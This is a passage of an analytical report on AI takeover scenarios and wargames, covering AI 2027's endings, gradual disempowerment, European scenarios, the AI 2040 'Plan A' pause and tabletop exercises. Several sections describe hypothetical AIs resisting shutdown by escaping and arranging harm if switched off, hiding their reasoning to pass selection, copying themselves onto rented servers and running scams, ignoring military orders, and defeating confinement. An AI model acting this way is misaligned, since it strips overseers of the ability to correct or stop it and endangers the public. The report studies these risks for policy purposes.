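Readers found other weak points. One thought the public would hardly notice four hospital deaths, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to change policy. Another, commenting on a copy that the AI Futures Project posted on the forum LessWrong, asked when the AIs start to own their resources instead of depending on companies for them. Someone replied that this happens once an AI has enough loyal military power to stop others from taking the resources away. On that view, when humans lose control depends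 more on when armies start to rely on the AI than on how clever it is.

### Is the hopeful ending possible?

Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one. He writes in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He expects a real Agent-4 to have read AI 2027 and learned that a committee might shut it down. He thinks it would therefore escape early, arrange for something bad to happen if anyone switched it off, and look for a country willing to host it. Much of this happens in the 2026 scenario.

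He also doubts that presidents would respond correctly to the evidence. They are used to managing people, so they would ask for better oversight of the AI they have, when they need a fundamentally different kind. If one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, some researchers would take the models elsewhere. He thinks only a worldwide halt would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. He worries about the method behind the Safer models too, because choosing the AIs whose reasoning looks safe can reward them for hiding what they think.

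In comments that the AI Futures Project published with the 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo concedes the main point, calling it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He and his co-authors had never presented the two endings as equally likely. They wrote the race ending by following what seemed most plausible, and the slowdown ending by looking for the likeliest way that humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend the slowdown ending either, and the project now proposes Plan A, which, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

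The slowdown ending therefore describes what people would need in order to recover after letting things go so far. If Harms is right about Agent-4, the October vote comes too late, and the last real chance was before OpenBrain let an AI it couldn't understand run its security.

### Is the takeover too fast or too certain?

Other readers think the story exaggerates the danger. When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted *AI 2027*, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving as soon as the story depicts. The commenter acknowledged that people certain of doom or utopia would have no use for the winnings, but called that certainty a "super extreme view". The offer shows the commenter's confidence but gives little reason to share it, and a bet about dates can't settle whether the takeover would happen once the AI existed.

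Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the story as roughly their mode, the most likely course of events, and say that their median date for AGI was somewhat later. In July 2025 the project moved its median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers another year and a half later. Harms explains that a story written one plausible step at a time tends to place events too early because it leaves out surprises such as wars, scandals and new laws, which can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. He expects events to go only slightly slower than in the story if nothing unusual happens, but he also thinks there is a decent chance that the world has decades.

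Much of the dispute about speed is over how much extra researchers help when computing power is scarce. AI 2027 already assumes they help much less than one might expect. In March 2027 OpenBrain gains the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times faster. By June the algorithms improve ten times faster, but about half of AI progress has come from adding computing power, which is still growing at its normal rate. Overall progress is therefore about five times faster (half of 10 plus half of 1 is 5.5). Someone who thinks the need to run experiments slows progress even more than this could accept everything else in the story and still reject its dates.

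A slower version would change who has a chance to intervene. The story allows nine months between the first superhuman programmer, in March 2027, and the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. At a fifth of the speed, which is within the authors' range, those nine months would become almost four years and end in December 2030. A presidential election would take place during that time, researchers would have years to study Agent-3, and the decision whether to trust the next model would come up many times instead of once. But officials would also have four years to get used to taking the AI's advice.

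## Scenarios in which control is lost gradually

*AI 2027* presents a committee vote as the moment when humans could have kept control. Other scenarios have no such vote. In them, no AI plots a takeover and most people act sensibly, yet after some years nobody can change what the AI systems do.

### A slow failure and an abrupt one

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential early scenario of gradual loss of control. It has a slow part and an abrupt part, with different causes.

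Christiano expects the slow loss of control to begin as easily measured goals win out over goals that are harder to measure. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, and trial and error works best when results are easy to measure. It suits persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but works badly for helping him decide whether he should, because no quick test shows whether he chose well. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and the AI would eventually do this by hiding the force's failures and suppressing the complaints. Investors who try to improve the world with their profits would end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

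For a while people notice these problems and fix them with better measures or new restrictions. But as the system grows more complex, AI that pursues measurable targets also starts designing the fixes, so they have the same flaw. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people sense that something is wrong, and some countries slow down and fall behind their rivals. But experts can reasonably argue over whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, and people are getting richer.

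The abrupt part of Christiano's scenario involves AI systems that seek influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. Such systems stay useful and look harmless until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and afterwards people can't get rid of the systems. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The loss of control is sudden, but years of growing dependence make it possible. Christiano adds that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

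Gradual loss of control might not take long, even if no single day is decisive. In the discussion under the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that in-between states are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who could no longer undo it would soon lose almost everything else. Christiano had already conceded that the gradual phase could look brief to an onlooker and that the essay was misleading in that sense. He guessed that a robot takeover might follow about a year after things went badly wrong. He focused on the earlier period because he thinks it includes people's last chances to prevent the outcome.

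### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano's slow failure requires AI systems with badly chosen targets. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people, and that need falls as AI replaces human work. Jan Kulveit also played the AIs in the 2024 game at The Curve.

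The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, most of that money stops going to workers. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and employers stop training people for jobs that AI will soon do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests an intermediate stage in which workers compete with teams of humans and AI. If the people in the winning teams have mostly stopped using their own judgement, the work may already reflect human values less.

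Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but their share of economic power shrinks. If workers start with 60% of all income, and their pay rises by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%, then after 20 years they earn about 80% more but their share has fallen to 16%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

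Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil, which can give its citizens less attention. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do to the population they come from. Automated forces would weaken that limit. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. The AI systems could gain this influence just by being good at their jobs, without seeking power as the AI advisers in the "Optimal China" game did.

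Culture is a less obvious case of gradual loss of control. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it may have spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

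Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three systems may not keep each other in check, because using one to repair another can just move the problem. If people lose their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People might live well, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. If the government also protected them from harmful AI content, it would gain power over what they read. Companies that profit from AI could meanwhile spend money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

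Because this scenario has no single faulty machine to repair, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says much of the remedy lies in how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures but acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people at almost everything. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. If people keep doing something valuable that AI can't do, companies and governments will still need them, and the loss of control should stall.

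### Five European scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes both gradual and sudden loss of control. It arranges the scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and gives each one two endings. The table shows who has control at the end.

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
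|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | A Bright Winter: ordinary users, for whom AI is one more tool | Decentralised Mayhem: anyone with a copy, since nobody can recall the copies |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy: a few companies, whose AI does 40% of American cognitive work | Silicon Blackmail: three companies that governments dare not defy |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia: governments that license a few companies | Unstable Pause: the American and Chinese governments, which are loosening their own limits |
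| Arms Race | Hot War: military leaders, who increasingly defer to AI | Multipolar World: three blocs that monitor one another |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution: mostly AI systems, which consult people | Loss of Control: AI systems with their own goals |

Big AI shows governments and the public gradually losing control to companies, although elections still take place and the AI still obeys its makers. By mid-2027 three American companies have about 85% of the market for advanced AI, and soon office workers use the leading companies' tools because they have no real alternative. In Silicon Blackmail, the European Union proposes stricter data rules, the companies warn that they may withdraw their services, and the EU backs down. The companies then make the same threat to American states. The EU's retreat is an identifiable event, but European businesses had already become too dependent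 on the companies for the dispute to end differently.

In Take-off, people lose control to the AI itself, and Özcan and colleagues show this through small changes in working habits. In 2027, when researchers suggest an experiment, the AI often tells them it has already run it. In 2028, senior engineers defer to Pantheon, the leading American company's AI, and the chief executive starts asking it for strategic advice. By 2030, the leaders of many organisations mostly approve what AI recommends, though a year earlier they were still overruling it. Readers can compare these years within a few pages, so the shift is easier for them to see than for the characters, who live through it day by day.

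Both of Take-off's endings continue from this point. In The Cognitive Revolution, the AI systems mostly look after people, although they sometimes divert resources to mathematical problems that interest them. In 2032 humanity decides to slow down and consider what future it wants. Take-off doesn't explain how people who no longer understand the economy could enforce that decision if the AI systems disagreed. In Loss of Control, drones assassinate dozens of leaders within 24 hours, and people discover that most advanced AI systems were never aligned. Nobody in 2030 could have known which ending was coming. Although the assassinations are sudden, people had already handed over the power they would have needed to respond.

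The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios around nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster and whether 20 or more countries sign a binding safety agreement. The team used judgement to narrow down the 512 possible combinations of answers. None of the questions is about how much influence people still have, and the team left out job losses because it saw them as a consequence of other factors. Yes-or-no questions suit a treaty better than a slow decline, which has no date on which the answer changes. Gradual loss of control appears in the details of the scenarios, but it didn't determine which scenarios the team chose.

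### Why live games miss slow change

A live game needs events for players to react to, and a gradual loss of control offers few. *Designing Public Safety Games and Tabletop Exercises*, a consultancy's guide, quotes the wargaming expert Peter Perla, who defines a wargame partly by a flow of events that shapes the players' decisions and is shaped by them.

The simulated time is also short. If people's influence over their government fell by 5% a year, it would fall by 0.1% in the week that Robot Insurgency covers, and by about 1% in a three-month round of the AI Futures Project's exercise. Over a full 12-year game of Intelligence Rising, it would fall by 46%, but none of the game's scores would reflect the drop.

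The choice of roles in wargames makes a gradual loss of control even harder to depict. Most players are presidents, ministers or chief executives, who would probably be among the last to lose their influence. Players rarely represent the people who would lose it earlier, such as junior staff and ordinary voters. The Montréal version of the AI Futures Project's exercise has a role for the press and public, but one player can hardly show millions of people each relying on AI a little more every month.

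The facilitator has to tell the players what has changed. In the invented game from the start of this report, she might announce that ministers now accept nine out of ten of the AI's recommendations. The players would immediately see a problem, but real ministers would have accepted each recommendation separately, usually for a good reason, and nobody would have told them the total. If the facilitator withholds the figure, the players may finish the game believing they are still in charge. She can correct that belief by revealing the figure in the debrief, but by then the players can no longer act on it.

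Some exercises come closer to depicting a gradual loss of control. The Ottawa exercise included Precarious Precipice, but participants were given that world as a starting point and didn't play through the handover of decisions. Outside AI, *Gaming the Political Economy of Conflict* (Enbaye, 2024) describes a tabletop exercise about the political and economic interests behind the conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The project tried out successive versions over 18 months. Designers can evidently build a game around incentives as well as emergencies, but it takes a lot of work.

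Computer simulations can run for as long as their designers like. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents one in which simulated people hand their thinking to AI. The program occasionally takes the AI away to check whether their own abilities have declined. It was designed to test a way of measuring this decline, so it can't show how fast real people would lose their skills.

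A live game could borrow the idea by having the facilitator secretly record what each team delegates, then remove the AI without warning in a late turn and ask the players to run their ministry or company without it. If some groups saw the record every turn and others never did, the organisers could also learn how much of the players' caution comes from being told how much they have delegated.

### Would people notice and stop it?

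One objection is that people would resist years of decline. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also have different institutions, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely. Jedlička expects serious conflict between people who live off AI and people who lose out because of it. This conflict could start before AI is especially powerful, since people also react to what they expect.

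These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the means of correction also weaken during the decline. People therefore have the most power to resist at the beginning, when they have the least reason to. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If people do 60% of the work, a general strike can stop the economy, but if they do 5%, it mainly hurts the strikers. Boycotts require customers with money, and uprisings have a better chance when soldiers might refuse to shoot.

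The early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost the same as human workers, unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points because firms hired fewer people. They dismissed no one, so a union watching for layoffs would have seen nothing to protest against.

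So the disagreement is largely about timing, and whether enough people will object while their objections still matter. A clear incident would help people object in time. In the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, an AI called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. The company and the authorities shut it down, and the American president calls for a pause in new releases. In Big AI, companies gain vastly more power without a comparable shock, and nobody stops them. Özcan and colleagues wrote both stories, so the contrast is evidence only of what they find believable. Even a frightening incident can lead to the wrong response. In Take-off, terrorists use AI to make a virus, and governments tighten biosecurity while businesses continue to hand over their decisions to AI.

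Noticing the problem may not be enough either. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI could stop them from taking the work back. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published earlier that year, society handles AI more competently than Christiano expects, but the outcome is still worse than he expects. He also made alignment harder than he thinks it will be, so the story doesn't show that competence is useless. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order and that people might lose control permanently.

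People's ability to recover control depends on what they can still do for themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start tracking human influence now, for instance by measuring the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems. A slow decline lacks visible milestones, and such figures would provide some. But they could miss the decline in Take-off, because the leaders there personally approve every decision. It would be more informative to count how often those leaders overrule the AI and to check whether their organisations could function for a week without it.

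## Scenarios and games in which control is kept or regained

Scenarios about AI can end with people in control in three ways. People may never lose control, they may notice that they are losing it and stop the loss while the AI still has little power, or they may regain it from an AI that already has power and can resist. An off switch and a careful committee may be enough to stop the loss early, but they are of little use once an AI controls the army.

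### A deal that delays superintelligence

The most detailed story in which people never lose control is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". Thomas Larsen and five co-authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them.

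The United States and China make the deal in 2029. The US government thinks events are slipping out of its control, but it won't slow down alone because it fears China would overtake it. China has similar worries about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie suits it.

Neither government trusts the other, so they start with chips, which they can count. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, and only a few factories make them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the first year. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare their big sales and purchases, starting with companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the unit of computing power). Each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, while existing models keep running in data centres where devices check that nobody is training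 a new one.

By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. That would be about 2.8 million H100s, whereas the declarations eventually cover every company with more than about 2,800, or 0.001% of the total. But the authors expect much of the missing hardware to be scattered among smugglers' customers or out of use. In the story, satellite images reveal about half of the missing hardware, and the governments offer money and an amnesty for the rest.

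Training resumes in 2030 in monitored data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. Companies have to publish almost all their research, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. The governments steer progress towards bigger computers and away from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

In 2035, the AIs match the best human experts in every field, and both countries stop making them more capable. Nobody is sure yet that these AIs are aligned, so people rely on confining them. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander acknowledges that this confinement wouldn't hold a superintelligence, but it only has to hold expert-level AIs while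 huge numbers of them work on alignment. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if the AIs don't solve alignment.

A very long pause has dangers too, though. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last American-Russian treaty on nuclear arms expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university's computers. A secret project would keep advancing on hidden chips, although the team thinks it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

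If the deal collapsed, the world might have 10 or 100 times more computing power than before the deal, and the next race would be even faster. The plan therefore lets each country destroy the other's newest data centres, either with remote kill switches or because the centres are built within its reach. China builds in Canada and the United States in Mongolia, so that neither has to bomb the other's territory. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

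| Date in the story | What happens | Who could still reverse course |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Countries declare their chips and pause training | Either government, by leaving the deal or by refusing to restart training |
| 2030–2035 | Training resumes under a shared limit | National regulators, under pressure from other countries; either government can also destroy its rival's newest data centres |
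| 2035–2040 | Development pauses at the level of top experts | The same governments, which can extend the pause or switch the AIs off |
| From 2040 | AIs take over critical systems and move towards superintelligence | Eventually no human, unless the AIs agree |

In *AI 2040*, governments give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Presidents still make everyday policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. More and more institutions then hand over final authority, until people couldn't shut everything down even if they wanted to. So people do give up control, but on purpose and after a decade of preparation. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a co-author conceded that it may be very difficult to make AIs wise enough for this, and wished the team had thought about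 it more carefully.

Using the off switch also becomes more damaging well before 2040. By 2035, AIs and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by value, so a government that switched them off would halt most of its economy. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence. Under Plan A, every American receives a generous dividend, which replaces lost wages but doesn't make anyone less dependent on AI.

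### The authors' odds

In July the authors gave something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo soon revised his estimate, as he discussed with Lawfare, and by October the authors' range was 3 to 15%, according to Hamamoto. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Combining that estimate with the July range gives a chance of about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) to 17% (0.20 × 0.85) of getting Plan A and avoiding catastrophe.

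Secret projects account for less of the danger than one might expect. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team put the chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. Such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and it would struggle to use the legal AIs for its research without anyone noticing. Its chance of winning should be lower still, since that would take more than reaching expert level. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about this.

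The same person thought there was about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or become much weaker by 2040. This is hard to reconcile with a 15% chance of catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current race conditions. If the deal had a 50% chance of collapsing into a race that dangerous, the risk from collapse alone would be over 25%. The 15% figure makes sense only if a weakened deal still does some good, or if safety research during the deal makes the next race much less dangerous. Eli Lifland, another author, gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% for an all-out race. His estimate for Plan A fits better with such a fragile deal.

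### Testing a policy by writing the story

The story was written partly to find out where its authors' plan would break. Their *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, had explained the method. You try to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone is following their own incentives. For example, someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to say what America would do with its lead before China catches up. Someone who wants to make AI companies liable for harm can try adding that law to *AI 2027*. When OpenBrain suspects its own AI, Agent-4, and its rival DeepCent is two months behind, it is hard to see how the threat of a lawsuit would help.

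The authors' own plan failed this test at first. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers, but realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

The AI Futures Project treats the test as a minimum standard, since a policy can work in one plausible story and fail in most others. Writing a detailed story can also make its writers overconfident, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it. The writers also decide how much good luck to allow. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A, complained that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism.

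A live game is in one respect a harder test than a written scenario, because each player looks for ways to exploit the others, whereas a writer has to think of them all alone. In the two games Kwa compared, players agreed on a pause when the American government wanted one but not when only China did.

### What critics say about Plan A

Plan A describes in detail how governments would find hidden chips, but gives little detail on how they would settle a disagreement about what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators are alarmed because they test models before release, and such a model could pick up dangerous skills afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

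*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this deal is incomplete. Each country could cripple the other's economy, and the only procedure short of that is a phone call. China might one day decide that it needs its chips less than America does, and so trigger the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, but detecting a runaway AI would depend on a panel of experts who often disagree.

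One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author also thought even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the status quo. That may be true, but a government that agreed could still refuse to put its economy within a rival's reach.

The same critic doubts that China would feel weak enough to sign. The American lead in AI models was perhaps eight months, while China led in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. The author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Mowshowitz discusses a related worry, that China might accept equality but nothing less, while Washington might insist on staying ahead. He agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but notes that many agreements look impossible until somebody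 signs them. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Regulating American companies would slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American progress.

Governments could also use the inspection system to spy on people. People would use AI for almost everything, and nearly all of it would run on computers that governments can physically tap. The plan guarantees that companies won't store what some users write, but the full guarantee covers the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s, while up to 100 billion could run with no such guarantee. The critic sees little to stop either government from breaking even this promise. The author replied that Plan A could work with far more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives because fewer companies would be in charge and the public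 would know less about how they train their models. Another commenter was not reassured, and argued that any plan for spreading power has a close variant that concentrates it, and that the governments in charge would prefer that variant.

Some people fear AI more than the AI Futures Project does and want stricter limits on research. One commenter on the project's announcement predicted that researchers would discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Because Plan A makes research public, everybody would then know how, and tracking large data centres would no longer help. The commenter wanted to restrict publication, as the United States has done with military radar. Another participant replied that if only the two governments knew about such a method, each could use it in secret, and it was unclear how their deal would survive. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders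 to spot dangerous practices, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* presents this outside scrutiny as the main benefit of openness.

The authors also describe a full shutdown, Plan S, which they say might even be better than Plan A. They still prefer Plan A because they expect any deal to break down eventually, and a world that had frozen AI would probably have learned less about alignment by then. The choice depends a lot on how long the United States and China could keep an agreement. If they could keep it for 50 years, there would be little reason to hurry towards expert-level AI, but if it lasted only ten, a freeze might leave the next race almost as dangerous as the one it interrupted.

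Many other critics don't believe superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz thinks they are wrong, but agrees that anyone who holds that view should oppose something that requires as much sacrifice as Plan A.

### Pauses and secret defections in Intelligence Rising

According to Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox, pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often averted disaster in the game Intelligence Rising. But teams rarely managed to agree on a pause, and when they did, at least one party usually defected.

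The facilitators tested these agreements with a secret defection check, in which each party privately tells the facilitator whether it will keep its word. A team can therefore promise a pause in front of everyone and continue its research. An agreement can easily fail even if most parties are honest. If each of four teams independently has a 25% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 68% (1 − 0.75⁴).

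Asking the question may encourage players to cheat, since it reminds them that they can, and a player who gets caught suffers only some embarrassment. But a real president would have advisers to suggest cheating. The declarations and inspections in Plan A are meant to expose this kind of secret choice before it does much damage.

The rules help explain why pauses worked so well. A team makes a safety roll only when it deploys AGI or CAIS, so nobody can fail one during a pause. The pause also has to last only until the session ends, which may be a few turns away. Plan A, by contrast, has to last more than a decade, and its own team gives it about an even chance of doing so in good shape.

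The pauses in these games come in time, but they depend on players agreeing before anyone has the most advanced technology, because no team that had it held back over imminent safety concerns. AI 2027's slowdown ending leaves less margin, because by then Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's security and has to accept its own shutdown.

### Winning control back

Few games or stories show people taking control back from an AI that already has power. Players in Robot Insurgency ask for shutdown tools but never get to use them, and Intelligence Rising ends before anyone could try to regain control.

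The Centre for Future Generations shows people recovering from Nova's escape, but Nova didn't control anything that people needed. The scenarios that Stix and colleagues class as bounded loss of control are better examples of regaining control. In one, people pull hijacked infrastructure systems offline. To do that, they have to know where the AI is running, be able to reach the machines, and survive without what those machines did.

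People can't count on any of that against a superintelligence that has copied itself around the world. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 story of competing AIs, humans regain some of their power only because the AI Elara-3 bargains for them. Even this partial recovery depends on humans never having lost control completely, because they needed at least one powerful AI on their side before the crisis began.

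Recovery is rare in these stories partly because many writers think nobody could defeat a superintelligence, and they may be right. But an AI could do great damage long before it was that capable, and then it would matter a lot whether officials could find its copies and shut them down while keeping hospitals running. An exercise could test this by continuing for several turns after the AI escapes, with one player playing the AI and another deciding which machines the government can reach.

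## Do players assume they will stay in charge?

In a game, a player orders a shutdown by telling a facilitator across the table. A real order would have to pass through officials, companies and computer networks, some of which the AI might already have compromised. Players may overlook this difference. They may also take for granted that their character will still have the authority to give orders next turn. The assumption of continued agency covers both habits, but a player can have one without the other. For example, someone playing a president might expect a coup but not consider whether their orders would get through.

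The claim that players assume they will stay in charge is about what they believe, but reports on games mostly record what players say and do. A player who orders a shutdown without asking who will carry it out may have forgotten the question, or may have deliberately left it to the facilitator. Asking players to rate how confident they are that their orders will work would test the claim more directly. Without such ratings, the evidence is a few observations, plus inferences from how designers build the games.

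### What players have said and done

Once players in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario knew that they were facing rogue AI agents, all four groups recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign partners and civil society. But Smith and colleagues report that players in only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications system. The other three groups apparently planned to coordinate over networks that the agents might control.

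This is weak evidence for a general habit. The notetakers were looking for key issues and missing capabilities, so they may not have recorded every passing doubt. Players were also told that anything the scenario didn't mention was the same as today, so they could reasonably have assumed that telephones still worked. And all four groups were pessimistic about other things, including a large-scale shutdown and the state of critical infrastructure. They questioned whether the government had the right tools, but most groups don't seem to have asked whether their instructions would reach the people using those tools.

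Intelligence Rising provides some evidence about the other habit, expecting one's role to keep its power. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* comes closest to a direct statement from facilitators, reporting that players objected to the idea that one company could capture the future. They may have been right, since governments have armies and courts and can nationalise a company. Or they may have found it hard to accept a world in which their own team no longer mattered. If the second explanation is correct, the winning company's players should have objected less than everyone else.

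Players can't always prevent such an outcome, whatever they think of it. According to Win-Win, Kokotajlo's games often end with just one person winning.

Some players don't assume they will stay in charge. In the November 2024 game at The Curve, the humans handed their decisions to the AIs knowing they would lose everything if the AIs were misaligned. Mowshowitz's *AI #92* also mentions a running joke in that game, in which the person playing NATO and America's allies kept pointing out how those countries had made themselves mostly irrelevant.

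A game in Washington, based on AI 2027, is harder to classify. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay by one of the players, describes how the AI openly went rogue and the humans shut it down internationally by unplugging all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone.

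The shutdown order worked around the world in that game, which is more cooperation than most real governments could expect. The players also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, and according to the essay, they acted as if they had unlimited time to build something safer. They seem to have assumed that they would still be in charge when they were ready to start again. The humans lost despite worldwide compliance with the shutdown order.

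### How the format keeps players in power

A game's rules may keep players in power even if they expect to lose it. Each team in Intelligence Rising gets two policy actions per turn, and a government that had become a figurehead would still get both. In Robot Insurgency, the president's advisers hold a second meeting regardless of what they recommended at the first, because RAND wrote both turns in advance. The AI can't stop the second meeting or persuade the president to ignore it.

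Organisers have practical reasons to keep players involved. Participants have given up an afternoon, and the facilitator of a RAND exercise is there to draw out responses and discussion, which is difficult if many of the characters can no longer act. At The Curve, for example, when Mowshowitz's first character lost his power, Mowshowitz took over another and stayed at the centre of events.

Designers also tend to give players powerful roles. The Intelligence Rising facilitators note that actors without much power barely affected their early games. Leaving these actors out makes sense in a game about strategy, but the people playing them would be the first to find that nobody acts on their decisions.

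The usual way of resolving moves makes it easy to overlook whether anyone carries out an order. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025), Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar describe military games at the US Naval War College, where they teach. Both teams write orders, and a group of adjudicators, often subject experts, debates the result and sometimes rolls dice. The adjudicators have to decide whether a ship's missile hits, but they have less reason to ask whether the captain received the order to fire. In a game about AI, that could be the more important question, because the AI may be running the network that carries the order.

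The person playing the AI could raise the question, but only by quickly thinking of a way to interfere with a particular order. If nobody at the table thinks of one, the order goes through. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. This applies to the AI player and the facilitator as much as to the human side.

Even a thorough series of games can miss something important. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. Compton and colleagues argue that the games were good preparation, which seems right, since one surprise in almost four years is not many. But those officers were imagining what other humans might do, and a superintelligence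 could probably think of more tactics that its opponents hadn't considered.

### The fleet that came back

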